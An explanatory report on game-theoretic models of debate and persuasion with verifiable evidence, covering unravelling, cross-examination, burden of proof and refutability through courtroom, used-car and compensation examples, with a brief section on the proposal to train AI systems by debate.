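# Debate games with verifiable evidence: when a judge can be persuaded

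## What is a debate game with verifiable evidence?

A debate game with verifiable evidence is a mathematical model of a dispute in front of a judge who does not know the facts. Two people who do know them want opposite verdicts. Each can show the judge evidence or withhold it, but neither can fake it. The judge decides from what they show, knowing that each chose it in order to win. Trials are the obvious example. Lipman and Seppi, in *Partial Provability in Communication Games*, add advertising, lobbying, political debates and proxy contests (shareholder fights over who runs a company).

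A debate game builds on the persuasion game that the economist Paul Milgrom described in *Good News and Bad News* (1981), in which an interested party tries to sway a decision by choosing which facts to report. Milgrom's worked example had only one such party, a salesman who knows several things about his product and can report or conceal any of them but cannot misreport them. A debate game adds an opponent. Milgrom also named courtroom battles as an application of persuasion games.

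Later authors call one side senders, litigants or debaters, and the other a listener, receiver or jury. This report uses "advocate" and "judge" for all of them. An advocate wants one fixed verdict whatever the truth is, so a prosecutor in these models would be just as happy to convict an innocent man as a guilty one. This assumption is unfair to real prosecutors, but it makes the judge's problem as hard as possible, because she cares only about getting the verdict right and no advocate shares that aim.

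### A suspect, a motive and an opportunity

A small example, adapted from *The first and last word in debates* (D'Agostino and Seidmann, 2020), shows all the parts. The police have a suspect who is guilty only if he had both a motive and an opportunity. Everyone agrees that he had at least one, which leaves three possibilities: motive only, opportunity only, or both. Each is a *state*, a full description of the facts that decide which verdict is right. Suppose their probabilities are 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3, respectively. These probabilities are the *prior*, which everyone, including the judge, starts from.

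There are two possible witnesses, one who can prove motive and one who can prove opportunity. Each is available if and only if what she would prove is true, and either advocate can call any available witness.

| State | Prior probability | Right verdict | Witnesses available to both advocates | What the first advocate can show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motive only | 0.5 | Acquit | Motive | Motive |
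| Opportunity only | 0.2 | Acquit | Opportunity | Opportunity |
| Both | 0.3 | Convict | Motive and opportunity | Motive, opportunity, or both |

First, a random draw determines the state, and the advocates learn it. One advocate, the *leader*, then shows evidence. The other, the *follower*, sees that evidence and can respond by calling any of the available witnesses, including one the leader has already called, or can call nobody. Finally, the judge gives her verdict. D'Agostino and Seidmann require the leader to show some evidence, to represent the burden of proof in a real trial.

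The judge knows the whole table. What she does not know is which row she is in.

The advocates have little choice when the suspect is innocent. If he had only a motive, the leader has to call the motive witness, and the follower can only call her again. They have a real choice about what to hide only when he is guilty. Although the two witnesses together prove guilt, no combination of witnesses proves innocence. A defence lawyer whose client never had the opportunity has no witness who can say so. D'Agostino and Seidmann (2021), in *The Order of Presentation in Trials*, a later version of the same work, use the term partial provability for games in which the available evidence may fail to prove either guilt or innocence, even if someone shows all of it.

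### What makes evidence hard

*Hard evidence*, or verifiable evidence, is a message that an advocate can send only when it is true. Each piece of evidence is usually modeled as a set of states that contains the true one. The motive witness is the set {motive only, both}. When she testifies, the judge can rule out "opportunity only" but no other state. The opportunity witness is the set {opportunity only, both}. If both testify, the true state must be "both", since it is the only state in both sets. D'Agostino and Seidmann also require that a witness rule out at least one state, since the judge would learn nothing from a set containing every state.

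An advocate's *evidence set* in a given state is all the hard evidence it could show. In the example, the evidence set is different in every row of the table, so an advocate who knows its own witnesses also knows the state.

Hard evidence can still mislead. In Milgrom's version, a salesman's report can be precise or so vague that it covers every possibility, as long as it is never false. But the buyer can detect when the salesman is concealing something. The judge in the suspect's case can't, because a prosecutor who calls only the motive witness looks the same whether he is hiding the other witness or never had her.

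These games assume that nobody can lie. In support of this assumption, Milgrom points to product demonstrations and truth-in-advertising laws. D'Agostino and Seidmann consider physical proof, documents and testimony, and they suppose that cross-examination brings out everything a witness knows, which may be optimistic. In a survey of the field, *Bayesian explanations for persuasion*, Little (2023) grants that the assumption may seem extreme but notes that similar results arise if the listener gets a separate signal of whether the message was correct.

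Two further conditions on evidence are common. *Full reports* means that an advocate may show any combination of its evidence, including all of it. Trials roughly satisfy this condition, since each side may call as many relevant witnesses as it likes, but a debate with a strict time limit does not. Glazer and Rubinstein study a case where each side may make only one argument in *A Game Theoretic Approach to the Pragmatics of Debate*. *Shared evidence* means that both advocates always hold the same evidence set, as they do in the table. In law, discovery rules bring this about by requiring each side to disclose its witnesses and documents to the other before the trial. Federal civil courts in the United States have had such rules since 1938.

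### Why talk alone does not work

Verifiable evidence differs from *cheap talk*, which *Cheap Talk, Coordination, and Entry* (Farrell, 1987) defines as "costless, nonbinding, nonverifiable communication". "My client was nowhere near the building" is cheap talk because the defence can say it whichever of the three states is true.

Little explains why a rational listener learns nothing from such statements when the speaker always wants the same thing. If some sentence made the judge more willing to acquit, the defence would say it in every state. The judge would then learn nothing from it about which state she is in, so it could not make her more willing to acquit. Wolitzky (2024), in the MIT course notes *Lecture 4*, accordingly lists a sender who always wants the same action among the cases where no equilibrium is informative.

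Adding a second advocate does not help the judge if both can say anything whatever the truth is, and each wants the same verdict whatever the truth is. Their contest is then the same in every state, so the suspect is as likely to be acquitted if he is guilty as if he is innocent. Hard evidence changes this because what the advocates can present depends on the state. If the suspect had no opportunity to commit the crime, nobody can call a witness who proves that he did.

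### Designing the test instead

Economists also study *Bayesian persuasion*, a different kind of persuasion that is easy to confuse with this one because its best-known example also involves a prosecutor. The sender designs a test before knowing the result, and must then report the result in full. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) describes a prosecutor who chooses which forensic tests to run and whom to subpoena. Three in ten defendants are guilty, the same share as in the suspect's case, and the judge convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence.

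A perfect investigation would lead the judge to convict 30 percent of defendants. The prosecutor can get more convictions by choosing a less accurate one that points to guilt for every guilty defendant and for three out of every seven innocent ones. Out of a hundred defendants, it flags the 30 who are guilty and 30 of the 70 who are innocent. A flagged defendant is then as likely to be guilty as innocent, which is just enough for the judge to convict. She therefore convicts 60 percent of all defendants, even though she knows which investigation the prosecutor chose and why.

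That prosecutor influences the judge only by choosing the test in advance, and he never hides anything. In a debate game, the evidence already exists, the advocates know what it is, and they influence the judge by choosing what to show.

*Rules and Commitment in Communication* (Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego, 2021) combines cheap talk, disclosure of hard evidence and Bayesian persuasion in one model with a single sender. The model varies whether the sender can misreport and how likely the sender is to be bound by a reporting plan announced before learning the state. In the model, making the sender more likely to be bound makes unverifiable messages more informative and verifiable ones less so. When the sender can never revise the plan, verifiability no longer matters. Debate games are at the opposite extreme, because the advocates commit to nothing in advance and persuasion depends entirely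 on verifiability.

### From evidence to a verdict

In D'Agostino and Seidmann's model, the judge loses *d* if she convicts an innocent suspect and 1 − *d* if she acquits a guilty one, where *d* is between 0 and 1. If she thinks the probability of guilt is *q*, her expected loss is *d*(1 − *q*) from convicting and (1 − *d*)*q* from acquitting. Convicting has the smaller expected loss when *q* is above *d*, so *d* is the *standard of proof*, the probability of guilt above which she prefers to convict.

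The standard in the suspect's case is 0.5, which means that convicting an innocent person is as bad as letting a guilty one go. This is closer to a civil court's balance of probabilities than to proof beyond reasonable doubt. At a standard of 0.9, a wrongful conviction would be nine times as bad as a wrongful acquittal.

The judge uses *Bayes' rule* to compute *q* from the evidence. The probability of a state given the evidence is the state's prior probability times the probability of seeing that evidence in that state, divided by the overall probability of seeing that evidence. With no evidence, she puts guilt at 0.3 and acquits. Suppose she learns only, from a neutral source, that the suspect had a motive. This rules out "opportunity only", so the probability of guilt becomes 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.5) = 0.375, and she still acquits. If she instead learns only that he had an opportunity, the probability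 becomes 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.2) = 0.6, and she convicts.

But the judge's evidence comes from advocates who choose what to show. She learns that an advocate called the motive witness and that nobody called the opportunity witness. If the suspect had only a motive, she is certain to hear from the motive witness alone. The figure of 0.375 is right only if this is equally certain when he had both a motive and an opportunity. That depends on what the advocates have decided to show in that case, and their decision depends on how they expect her to interpret it. Game theory is used to analyze this mutual dependence.

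### Strategies and equilibrium

A *strategy* is a plan that gives a player's move in every situation the player might face. In the example, the leader's strategy is short because the leader has a choice only in the guilty state. The follower's strategy needs a move for each state and each thing the leader might have shown in that state, which makes five situations. The judge's strategy is her *decision rule*, which assigns a verdict, or a probability of each verdict, to everything she might be shown.

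Once the judge's rule is fixed, the two advocates are playing a *zero-sum game*, in which whatever one side gains the other loses. (The winner gets 1 and the loser gets 0, so the payoffs add up to one rather than zero, but this doesn't change how anyone plays.) The judge is not part of this game, and her losses, unlike the advocates', depend on the truth.

An *equilibrium* is a set of strategies and beliefs in which nobody gains by deviating and beliefs follow Bayes' rule wherever it applies. The rule doesn't apply when the judge sees evidence that nobody would ever show under the equilibrium strategies, because that evidence has probability zero and she would have to divide by zero. D'Agostino and Seidmann still require her beliefs to be consistent with the evidence in such cases. If both witnesses turn up when she expected only one, she has to conclude that the suspect is guilty.

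Without such a requirement, some strange outcomes count as equilibria. Milgrom gives the example of a buyer who ignores whatever the salesman reports, so the salesman may as well report nothing useful. Neither can gain by changing course alone, yet it is hard to believe that a buyer would disregard precise and relevant information about the product. Even with the requirement, a game can have several equilibria. The suspect's case, for example, has several, including one in which the judge convicts an innocent man.

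So far the judge has decided after seeing the evidence. Some models instead give her *commitment*, the ability to announce a decision rule in advance and keep to it, even if she would prefer a different decision once she has seen the evidence. Commitment can help because the advocates choose what to show with the announced rule in mind, so a well-chosen rule can lead them to show better evidence. Glazer and Rubinstein analyse debate this way and look for the rule that makes mistakes least likely. They then check whether a listener who was free to change her mind would still want to follow it. D'Agostino and Seidmann, who have ordinary trials in mind, do not let the judge commit.

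### The proposal to train AI systems by debate

AI researchers care about this because people increasingly want AI systems to answer questions that people cannot check for themselves. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes having the systems argue. Two AI agents receive a question, and each states an answer. They take turns making short statements up to a limit, and a human judge then decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. Each agent learns to maximise its own chance of winning by playing against a copy of itself, so the game is zero-sum. The proposal relies on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", and Irving and colleagues say that whether this holds in a particular setting is an empirical question. Most of what a debater writes is cheap talk, since it can produce any sentence it likes. But when a question concerns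 something too big for the judge to take in, such as an enormous image, the agents may reveal small parts of it. The proposal needs hard evidence here, because two debaters cannot usefully argue about whether a covered coin came up heads if nobody ever uncovers it.

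## Why does an opposing advocate help the judge?

A judge can sometimes learn everything she needs from a single advocate, even one who cares only about winning. Economists call the argument for this *unravelling*, and Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of it in 1981. A second advocate helps mainly where unravelling fails.

### One seller and a sceptical buyer

Suppose a used car is equally likely to be worth $1,000, $2,000, $3,000 or $4,000. The seller has an inspection report that states the value, and the buyer knows he has it. He can show it or withhold it, but he can't alter it. The buyer pays what she thinks the car is worth on average.

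Suppose no seller shows the report. The buyer then pays $2,500 for any car, which is less than the $3,000 and $4,000 cars are worth, so their owners show their reports. A buyer who meets a silent seller now knows that his car is worth $1,000 or $2,000, and she offers $1,500. At that price the owner of the $2,000 car loses $500 by keeping quiet, so he shows his report too. Only the $1,000 car is left, and a silent seller gets $1,000. The buyer learns the value of every car, although no seller wanted to help her.

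Milgrom has a shorter proof that skips the rounds. In equilibrium a seller must do at least as well as he would by revealing everything, so the buyer's estimate of his product can never be too low. But a buyer who uses Bayes' rule is right on average, so her estimates can't be too high either. Milgrom, who credits essentially the same argument to Grossman, calls the buyer's attitude "extreme skepticism", meaning she assumes the worst that the seller's report allows. If a seller proves only that his car is worth at least $2,000, she pays $2,000.

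This requires several assumptions. The seller can't lie, showing the report costs him nothing, and the buyer knows that he wants a high price. He can also prove the exact value. D'Agostino and Seidmann note that a lone litigant in Milgrom's game reveals the state if every state can be directly proved. The buyer also pays more whenever her estimate of the value rises, so each seller gains by distinguishing himself from sellers whose goods are worth less.

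The buyer also has to know that the report exists. Milgrom concedes that it is extreme to assume a buyer can detect concealment in this way, and hardly any real judge can.

### When the seller may have nothing to show

Now suppose half of the sellers never had their cars inspected and can't prove it. An owner with a bad report can pretend to be one of them.

Four of every eight sellers have no report, and their cars are worth $2,500 on average. The other four have reports, one for each value. If the owners of the $1,000 and $2,000 cars hide theirs, the buyer faces six silent sellers, whose cars are worth $13,000 in total, or $2,167 on average. The owner of the $2,000 car gains $167 by hiding his report. The owner of the $3,000 car would lose $833 by hiding his, so he shows it. No owner would gain by changing his choice, so the unravelling stops halfway.

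Before meeting the seller, the buyer gave each value a probability of one in four. After silence, she gives $1,000 and $2,000 a probability of one in three each, and $3,000 and $4,000 one in six each. She has learned something, but much less than before. She pays the right price on average, too much for the hidden bad cars and too little for the good ones that nobody inspected. If 80 percent of sellers had reports, only the owner of the $1,000 car would hide his, and a silent seller would get $1,750. As the share approaches 100 percent, that price falls to $1,000 and unravelling is complete again.

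Fluet and Lanzi (2021), in *Cross-Examination*, credit this point to Ronald Dye (1985) and Steven Shavell (1989). *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* gives a version in which a product test is occasionally inconclusive. A seller with a bad result stays silent and hopes the buyer will think the test was inconclusive.

### How much a lone prosecutor can obtain

A judge can choose between only two verdicts, whereas the car buyer could offer any sum. This restriction is enough to stop unravelling, even if the judge knows exactly what evidence the advocate holds.

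Kamenica and Gentzkow's prosecutor won convictions against 60 percent of defendants, though only half of those convicted were guilty, by committing in advance to an inaccurate test. This scheme required him to get convictions against only three in seven innocent defendants. If he couldn't commit, and instead chose a true statement to make after learning whether the defendant was guilty, he would want to use the damaging message against every innocent defendant. The judge would then stop believing it and convict only the guilty, who are 30 percent of all defendants.

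Titova and Zhang (2025), in *Persuasion with Verifiable Information*, show that the prosecutor can often win back the convictions he lost if there are enough different ways of being innocent. Suppose there is a 30 percent chance that the defendant is guilty and a 10 percent chance that he was in each of seven other streets at the time of the crime. The prosecutor has phone data, which he can present as precisely or vaguely as he likes. He draws a circle on the map around the crime scene and three of the seven streets. If the phone was inside the circle, he says only that. Half of the people inside the circle are guilty, so a judge with a standard of 0.5 is just willing to convict. If the phone was in one of the other four streets, the prosecutor can't truthfully place it inside the circle, and the judge acquits. The conviction rate is again 60 percent, even though the prosecutor has made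 no commitment.

The judge knows all of this, but she can't hold his vagueness against him as the car buyer would, because he is just as vague when the defendant is guilty. The circle is already enough for a conviction, so he gains nothing by giving an exact location. The owner of a $4,000 car, by contrast, always had something to gain by proving its value.

Titova and Zhang find that an outcome in which the judge never randomises is possible if and only if it meets two conditions. The advocate must do at least as well in every state as he would by proving that state outright, and each verdict must be the judge's best choice given the set of states in which she reaches it. With two verdicts, she therefore convicts all the guilty, plus any group of innocents small enough to keep the probability of guilt among the convicted at or above her standard. In the example, she may convict 30, 40, 50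 or 60 percent of defendants. The theory does not determine which, because that depends on how the prosecutor expects her to react to a vague statement.

### Adding an opponent

Suppose a defence lawyer has the same phone data. If the defendant was in one of the three innocent streets inside the circle, the defence shows the exact location and the judge acquits. The circle therefore no longer helps the prosecutor, and the only possible conviction rate is 30 percent.

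An opposing advocate also lets the judge believe what she sees, whereas with a lone advocate she has to think hard about what he left out to avoid being misled. Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, find that when the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed, competition can reduce or even eliminate the judge's need for strategic sophistication and for prior knowledge of the relevant facts. Beniers, Dur and Swank (2003), in *Sequential Advocacy*, describe the unsophisticated judge in this model as someone who draws no inferences from what people hide and learns only what they show her.

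Whenever a judge is about to make a mistake, one of the advocates stands to lose from it. If that advocate knows the truth and can prove it with little effort, the judge won't make the mistake. This works for a naive judge because the advocate who is about to lose does the necessary reasoning for her.

Milgrom and Roberts tested the conventional wisdom about competition between advocates and found it less general than it sounds. Competition is not always enough when the judge is unsophisticated or poorly informed. The number of advocates matters much less than whether their interests conflict. Two dealers who both want to sell the same kind of car have the same reason to hide its faults, so a naive buyer learns no more from two of them than from one. Milgrom and Roberts conclude that in some other settings the judge needs both competition and sophisticated scepticism.

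Even complete opposition isn't enough if the injured side can't prove its case. In the example of the suspect who had a motive, an opportunity or both, no witness can prove his innocence. If he had only an opportunity, the prosecution calls the opportunity witness, and a naive judge treats the testimony as if it came from a neutral source and convicts. To acquit him, the judge has to ask why the prosecution did not also call a motive witness. Lipman and Seppi look for ways for the judge to draw such inferences without knowing the advocates' strategies.

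### Silence from both sides

Both advocates may also be silent because neither has found anything. *The Burden of Proof in a Game of Persuasion* (Shin, 1994) studies an arbitrator who must decide how much compensation a defendant owes a plaintiff. Each side can prove things, but nobody can verify how much either side knows, so Shin says the unravelling argument has "no force". He finds a class of equilibria in which the arbitrator can still use a simple rule, based only on a probability distribution over the facts relevant to the award.

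A stripped-down criminal case gives an idea of how the judge can interpret silence. Suppose that the evidence, for anyone who has it, settles whether the defendant is guilty. The prosecution has it with probability *a* and the defence with probability *b*, independently. If he is guilty, the prosecution shows the evidence whenever it can, and the defence hides it. If he is innocent, the roles are reversed. Both sides are therefore silent with probability 1 − *a* when he is guilty and 1 − *b* when he is innocent, and Bayes' rule gives

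odds of guilt after silence = prior odds of guilt × (1 − *a*) / (1 − *b*).

If the two sides are equally well informed, the fraction is one and the judge learns nothing from the silence. If the prosecution has the evidence 80 percent of the time and the defence 40 percent, the fraction is one third. A judge who started at a 50 percent probability of guilt then ends up at 25 percent, because the prosecution would probably have found proof of guilt if there were any.

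By the same reasoning, silence from both sides can also count against the defendant, which is a less comfortable result. Suppose the defence is the better informed side, with the two sides' figures swapped, and the initial probability of guilt is 30 percent. If neither side presents evidence, that probability rises to about 56 percent. A judge who convicts above 50 percent would then convict a man against whom nobody had shown any evidence, because he would probably have been able to clear himself if he were innocent.

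D'Agostino and Seidmann explain that Shin uses "burden of proof" to mean the weight the judge places on each side's evidence in equilibrium. In the calculation above, the better informed side has more to lose from silence. D'Agostino and Seidmann use the term for a requirement that the leader show some evidence, which is closer to what lawyers mean. The two meanings can put the burden on different sides. A criminal court puts it on the prosecution however much the defendant knows, but a judge in the model who wants an accurate verdict would put more of it on the defendant if the defendant were better informed.

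Fluet and Lanzi have a worked example in which the opponent's silence makes a real difference to the verdict. A patient sues over complications after a treatment. Five percent of treatments are careless, and these always cause complications. Careful treatment causes them only in patients with a certain pre-existing condition, which 2.5 percent have. The court finds for the patient if carelessness is more likely than not. Knowing only that there were complications, it puts the probability of carelessness at

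0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.025) = 0.678.

Half of the patients have an old medical record that shows whether they had the condition. Patients show clean records and hide bad ones, so a patient who shows nothing looks slightly suspicious. If a record exists, the defence finds it 70 percent of the time and shows it if it is bad. When neither side shows a record, the court puts the probability of carelessness at 0.62. If the defence never looked, that probability would be only 0.52. The defence's search catches most of the patients who hide bad records, so the court can trust the remaining silent patients more.

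### Who should look for the evidence?

So far, each advocate either had evidence or didn't. In practice, someone usually has to look for it, and an opposing advocate may then be valuable for a reason unrelated to catching concealment.

In *Advocates*, Dewatripont and Tirole (1999) offer a reason why an opposing advocate helps the judge, and Beniers and colleagues set out the model behind it. In the model, a government can raise a budget, cut it or leave it alone. There may be a good reason to raise it, a good reason to cut it, both or neither. If there are both, they cancel out and the budget should stay as it is. The government can't verify evidence or effort in a way that a contract could rely on, so it can only pay according to the decision.

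Suppose a search for either reason costs the investigator $1,000 and succeeds 30 percent of the time. Suppose also that the government hires one neutral investigator and pays him a fee whenever the budget changes. If he searches for one reason, he earns the fee with probability 0.3. If he searches for both, he earns it only when he finds exactly one, with probability 2 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42. The second search raises his chance of a fee by only 12 percentage points, because he earns nothing if he finds both reasons. The fee therefore has to be $8,333 for the second search to be worth its cost to him. The government then expects to pay $3,500 for work that costs $2,000. This assumes that the investigator settles his whole plan in advance, since he would stop after a first success if he could.

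The government could instead hire two advocates, one paid only if the budget rises and the other only if it falls. Each earns his fee when he finds a reason for his side and the other finds nothing, which happens with probability 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. A fee of $4,762 is enough to make searching worthwhile, and the government expects to pay each advocate $1,000, which equals the cost of his work. If searches succeeded half the time or more, no payment that depended only on the decision would get the single investigator to search on both sides.

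This comparison somewhat understates the case for a neutral investigator, because it assumes one who doesn't care what happens to the budget. A conscientious official who wanted the right answer would need less pay. Beniers and colleagues also find that the partisans' advantage shrinks when evidence can turn up at different times. Once one side finds evidence for its position, the other can no longer win outright, so it stops searching unless the government also pays it for keeping the budget unchanged. But someone who has done no work can also collect that extra payment. The government can reduce the cost by having the two sides search in turn and basing the second side's fee on what the first has found, but this takes longer or leaves less time for each search.

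A person's opinions can also motivate them to search for evidence. In *Opinions as Incentives*, Che and Kartik (2007) study advisers who want the same thing as the decision maker but start from different beliefs about the facts. An adviser who disagrees more with the decision maker has a stronger incentive to find evidence that will change her mind, but reveals less of what he finds. Che and Kartik conclude that she should still pick someone who disagrees with her at least somewhat.

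A judge may do better with one biased expert than with two, even if the second is biased the other way. *Investment in Concealable Information by Biased Experts* (Navin Kartik, Frances Xu Lee and Wing Suen, 2017) shows this for experts who pay for information, can then hide it, and have payoffs that change in proportion to the judge's belief. In that setting, an expert searches less when others search more.

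Suppose guilt and innocence are equally likely, and the prosecution's expert learns the truth one time in three. If he shows nothing, the judge puts the probability of guilt at 0.4. If he shows proof of guilt, it rises to 1, a gain of 0.6. Now add a defence expert who learns the truth half the time and shows only proof of innocence. When the suspect is guilty, she has nothing to show, and her silence makes the judge think guilt more likely. With both experts silent, the judge puts guilt at 0.57, so proof of guilt gains the prosecution's expert only 0.43. If his search is expensive, he may now decide to skip it.

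This and the budget example differ mainly in who sets the stakes. Dewatripont and Tirole's decision maker chooses what to pay each side and can pay just enough. Kartik, Lee and Suen's experts already have their own stakes, which is closer to the situation of most litigants and lobbyists.

### Cross-examination

Common-law courts also deal with concealment by letting each side question the other's witnesses. John Henry Wigmore, the American authority on evidence, called cross-examination the "greatest legal engine ever invented for the discovery of truth", but he warned that a lawyer could use it to make the truth look like falsehood.

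Fluet and Lanzi model cross-examination as a test of whether the other side is hiding something. The questioning lawyer chooses the test that gives the best chance of winning. In the malpractice case, the defence can now question a patient who has shown no record. Every patient who is hiding a record does badly, and so do some who have nothing to hide. The number of these depends on how aggressive the questions are. The court knows which line of questioning the defence has chosen and takes it into account.

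Suppose first that the defence keeps searching for old records. Its best choice is a line of questioning that trips up about 26 percent of honest patients. If a patient does badly, the court is then exactly 50 percent sure that she is honest, which isn't enough for her to win. Patients now win 70 percent of cases instead of 88. The overall rate of wrong verdicts is still about 21 percent, because the drop in mistakes in favour of patients is matched by a rise in mistakes against them.

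But the defence will not keep searching, because questioning already exposes everyone who is hiding a bad record, and paying someone to find the record would waste money. The court realises this and becomes more suspicious of patients who show nothing. The defence can then use much rougher questioning. Around nine in ten honest patients do badly under it, and the court still finds against anyone who does badly. (Fluet and Lanzi give 92 percent. Setting the search probability to zero throughout their formula gives about 86, which doesn't change the conclusion.) Patients win roughly four cases in ten, and about a third of all verdicts are wrong.

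In the general model, Fluet and Lanzi find that cross-examination makes no difference to accuracy if the parties gather the same evidence as before. It reduces accuracy because both parties gather less. The questioner needs less evidence, and the party who expects questioning has less reason to look for any, because that party may appear deceitful whatever it does and can no longer count on hiding bad news.

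Lawyers can try to repair the damage by questioning their own witness again after the other side has finished. Fluet and Lanzi find that this gives the judge more information than cross-examination alone. Whether she then does better than with no questioning at all depends on how well the questions distinguish people who are hiding something from people who only appear to be. In the American dispute over university sexual assault hearings, one proposal was to let the accused submit questions to a neutral examiner, who would ask the most useful ones, so that the person choosing the final questions would not be trying to win.

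## When does the evidence settle the right verdict?

An opposing advocate can correct a judge's mistake only if it has the evidence to do so. Proof of the whole truth would be enough, but few litigants have that. *Robust Inference in Communication Games with Partial Provability* (Lipman and Seppi, 1995) shows that advocates often need much less. If they can make claims as well as show evidence, it may be enough that each can disprove the other's false claims.

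### Refuting a claim without proving the truth

Lipman (2002), in *Language and Economics*, illustrates this with a compensation case. Suppose a defendant has caused damage of some whole number of dollars between 1 and 1,000, and the judge wants to award exactly that amount. The plaintiff wants the highest possible award and the defendant wants the lowest. The plaintiff has no evidence. The defendant cannot prove what the damage was, but for every wrong figure he has a document that rules out only that figure.

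The judge has time for two messages. If she hears both from the defendant, he rules out only two of the 1,000 possible amounts. Lipman finds that in any equilibrium of that game, at least 998 of the amounts look the same to her. Hearing one message from the plaintiff may therefore help, even though the plaintiff has no evidence and has reason to exaggerate.

Suppose instead that the plaintiff names a figure and the defendant replies. The judge awards that figure unless the defendant disproves it, in which case she awards $1. If the damage was $640 and the plaintiff asks for $900, the defendant produces a document that rules out $900. The defendant can also disprove a figure that is too low, such as $500. $640 is the only figure the defendant can't disprove, so the plaintiff asks for it and gets it. The judge learns the exact amount, although neither side could have proved it.

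The judge learns more from this exchange than from 500 documents from the defendant, which would still leave 500 figures possible. Lipman concludes that "it is the combination of words with evidence that is critical". The plaintiff's figure is cheap talk that the judge should ignore on its own, but it helps her because it determines which of the defendant's documents matters. For this to work, the claim must be specific, since no single document could disprove "at least $600", and it must come before the defendant's reply. If the plaintiff spoke last, nobody could contradict him, and he would ask for the largest amount still possible.

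The judge also relies on the defendant being able to disprove every false figure. Suppose he finds the document he needs only 80 percent of the time, the plaintiff can't tell in advance whether he will, and the judge keeps to her rule. A plaintiff who falsely asks for $1,000 gets it one time in five and otherwise gets $1, for an average of about $201. Anyone who lost more than $200 still does best by telling the truth, but everyone else does better by asking for $1,000.

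### Believe unless refuted

In the compensation case, the judge had to know that the plaintiff wanted a high award, but Lipman and Seppi look for rules that require less knowledge. They call an inference rule *robust* if it leads the judge to full and correct conclusions even when she knows very little about the advocates' preferences or strategies. She may know only that their preferences conflict, meaning that for any two conclusions she might reach, one advocate prefers the first and another prefers the second. She doesn't have to know which advocate prefers which conclusion.

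Lipman describes the rule "believe unless refuted". The advocates speak in some order, each at least once, and on each turn an advocate names a state and shows some evidence. The judge provisionally accepts the first claim that comes with enough support. That claim stands until somebody shows evidence that could not exist if it were true. The refuter's own claim then replaces it, if it also has enough support. The judge concludes in favor of whatever claim is standing at the end.

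The judge has to ask for support because some false claims are impossible to refute. If the suspect in the earlier example had only a motive, no witness can contradict a prosecutor who says the suspect also had an opportunity. *Direct Implementation with Evidence* (2021) identifies when this happens. If an advocate cannot refute a false claim, any evidence he could show in the true state would also be available to him in the claimed state. So if the two evidence sets differ, the claimed state must provide evidence that the true state does not, and the judge can insist on seeing it.

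Let *M*(*s*) be the set of displays that an advocate can make in state *s*, where one display may include several pieces of evidence. Assume that every advocate can make the same displays. A state is poorer than *s* if it allows only some of the displays in *M*(*s*) and no others. Let *B*(*s*) be the displays in *M*(*s*) that are impossible in every poorer state. An advocate who claims *s* must make a display from *B*(*s*), a requirement Lipman calls the burden of proof. In the suspect's case, it works as follows.

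| Claim | Support the judge requires | Evidence that refutes the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Motive only | Motive witness | Opportunity witness |
| Opportunity only | Opportunity witness | Motive witness |
| Both | Both witnesses together | None |

The prosecution has to prove guilt here, while the defence can win with a claim of innocence that nobody refutes. The burden falls on the prosecution because guilt is the state with more evidence, not because of a presumption of innocence. If it took two alibi witnesses together to clear a suspect, the same rule would put the burden on the defence.

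### What must be provable

Lipman and Seppi give necessary and sufficient conditions for robust rules to exist. The sufficient condition in Lipman's simplified version is *refutability*. For any two different states *s* and *s*′, *B*(*s*) must contain a display that is not in *M*(*s*′), unless *M*(*s*′) contains everything in *M*(*s*) and more. So if the truth is *s* and someone has made a properly supported claim of *s*′, some display both disproves *s*′ and provides enough support for *s*.

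Lipman's theorem is that if refutability holds and the advocates' preferences conflict, a judge who believes unless refuted reaches the true state in every equilibrium among the advocates. To see why, suppose the true state is *s* but the judge ends up believing something else. Because their preferences conflict, some advocate would rather she believed *s*. If a false claim is standing when his turn comes, its supporter must have met the burden of proof, so the true state is not one of the poorer states that this burden excludes. By refutability, the advocate can then disprove the standing claim and support *s* with the same display. Nobody can refute *s* afterwards, because there is no evidence against a true claim. The advocate would therefore gain by speaking up, so the judge's mistake cannot be part of an equilibrium.

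Some condition like this is also necessary. Suppose two states call for different verdicts but allow the same displays. The advocates' contest is then the same in both, as it is with cheap talk, so no decision rule can make conviction more likely in one than in the other. Refutability rules this out because it cannot hold for two states with identical displays. In *Certifiable Pre-Play Communication*, Hagenbach, Koessler and Perez-Richet (2014) study a broader setting in which players make announcements before they act. They identify a class of games in which full revelation is possible if and only if the available evidence meets a precise richness condition.

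Refutability does not require much evidence. Suppose the state consists of twenty yes-or-no facts and an advocate can demonstrate only one per turn. If two advocates only demonstrated one fact each, the judge would learn at most two of the twenty. But if the first advocate has to state all twenty and gets one wrong, the other can refute the claim by demonstrating that fact. Lipman's general version allows advocates to demonstrate any *k* facts out of *N*. He adds that Glazer and Rubinstein's judge, who hears one argument from each side, could always reach the right verdict if the advocates could also make claims about all the facts.

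Refutability also holds when advocates can prove only a minimum. Suppose an accountant can show that a company earned at least $3 million but cannot rule out hidden earnings. Anyone who claims $3 million must document that much. If the true figure is $5 million, an advocate who wants the higher figure can document it, which disproves the lower claim. If nobody documents more than $3 million, the judge can conclude that the company earned no more than that.

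Under these results, the judge does not need to know the advocates' strategies, but to apply the burden of proof she must know what evidence would exist in every state, including those that did not occur. A judge in a real trial can only estimate this. The refutations must also be genuine, because a single forged document could defeat a true claim. Lipman points out that if someone might have forged a house deed, the deed proves only that the person named on it has owned the house or that someone committed forgery. The deed still rules out some states, but it no longer disproves every claim that the person never owned the house.

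### Why conflict reduces the amount of proof needed

A lone advocate's evidence has to rule out every false alternative that the judge might otherwise believe, unless the judge's scepticism can rule out the ones it leaves open. With an opponent present, one of the debaters only has to rule out the falsehood that the judge is about to accept. In the example with twenty facts, this takes one fact instead of twenty.

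The opponent must also want to rule out a false claim. If the defendant in the compensation case had secretly agreed to share the award with the plaintiff, he might leave a claim of $1,000 unanswered, and the judge would believe it. Lipman and Seppi therefore require conflict over every pair of conclusions.

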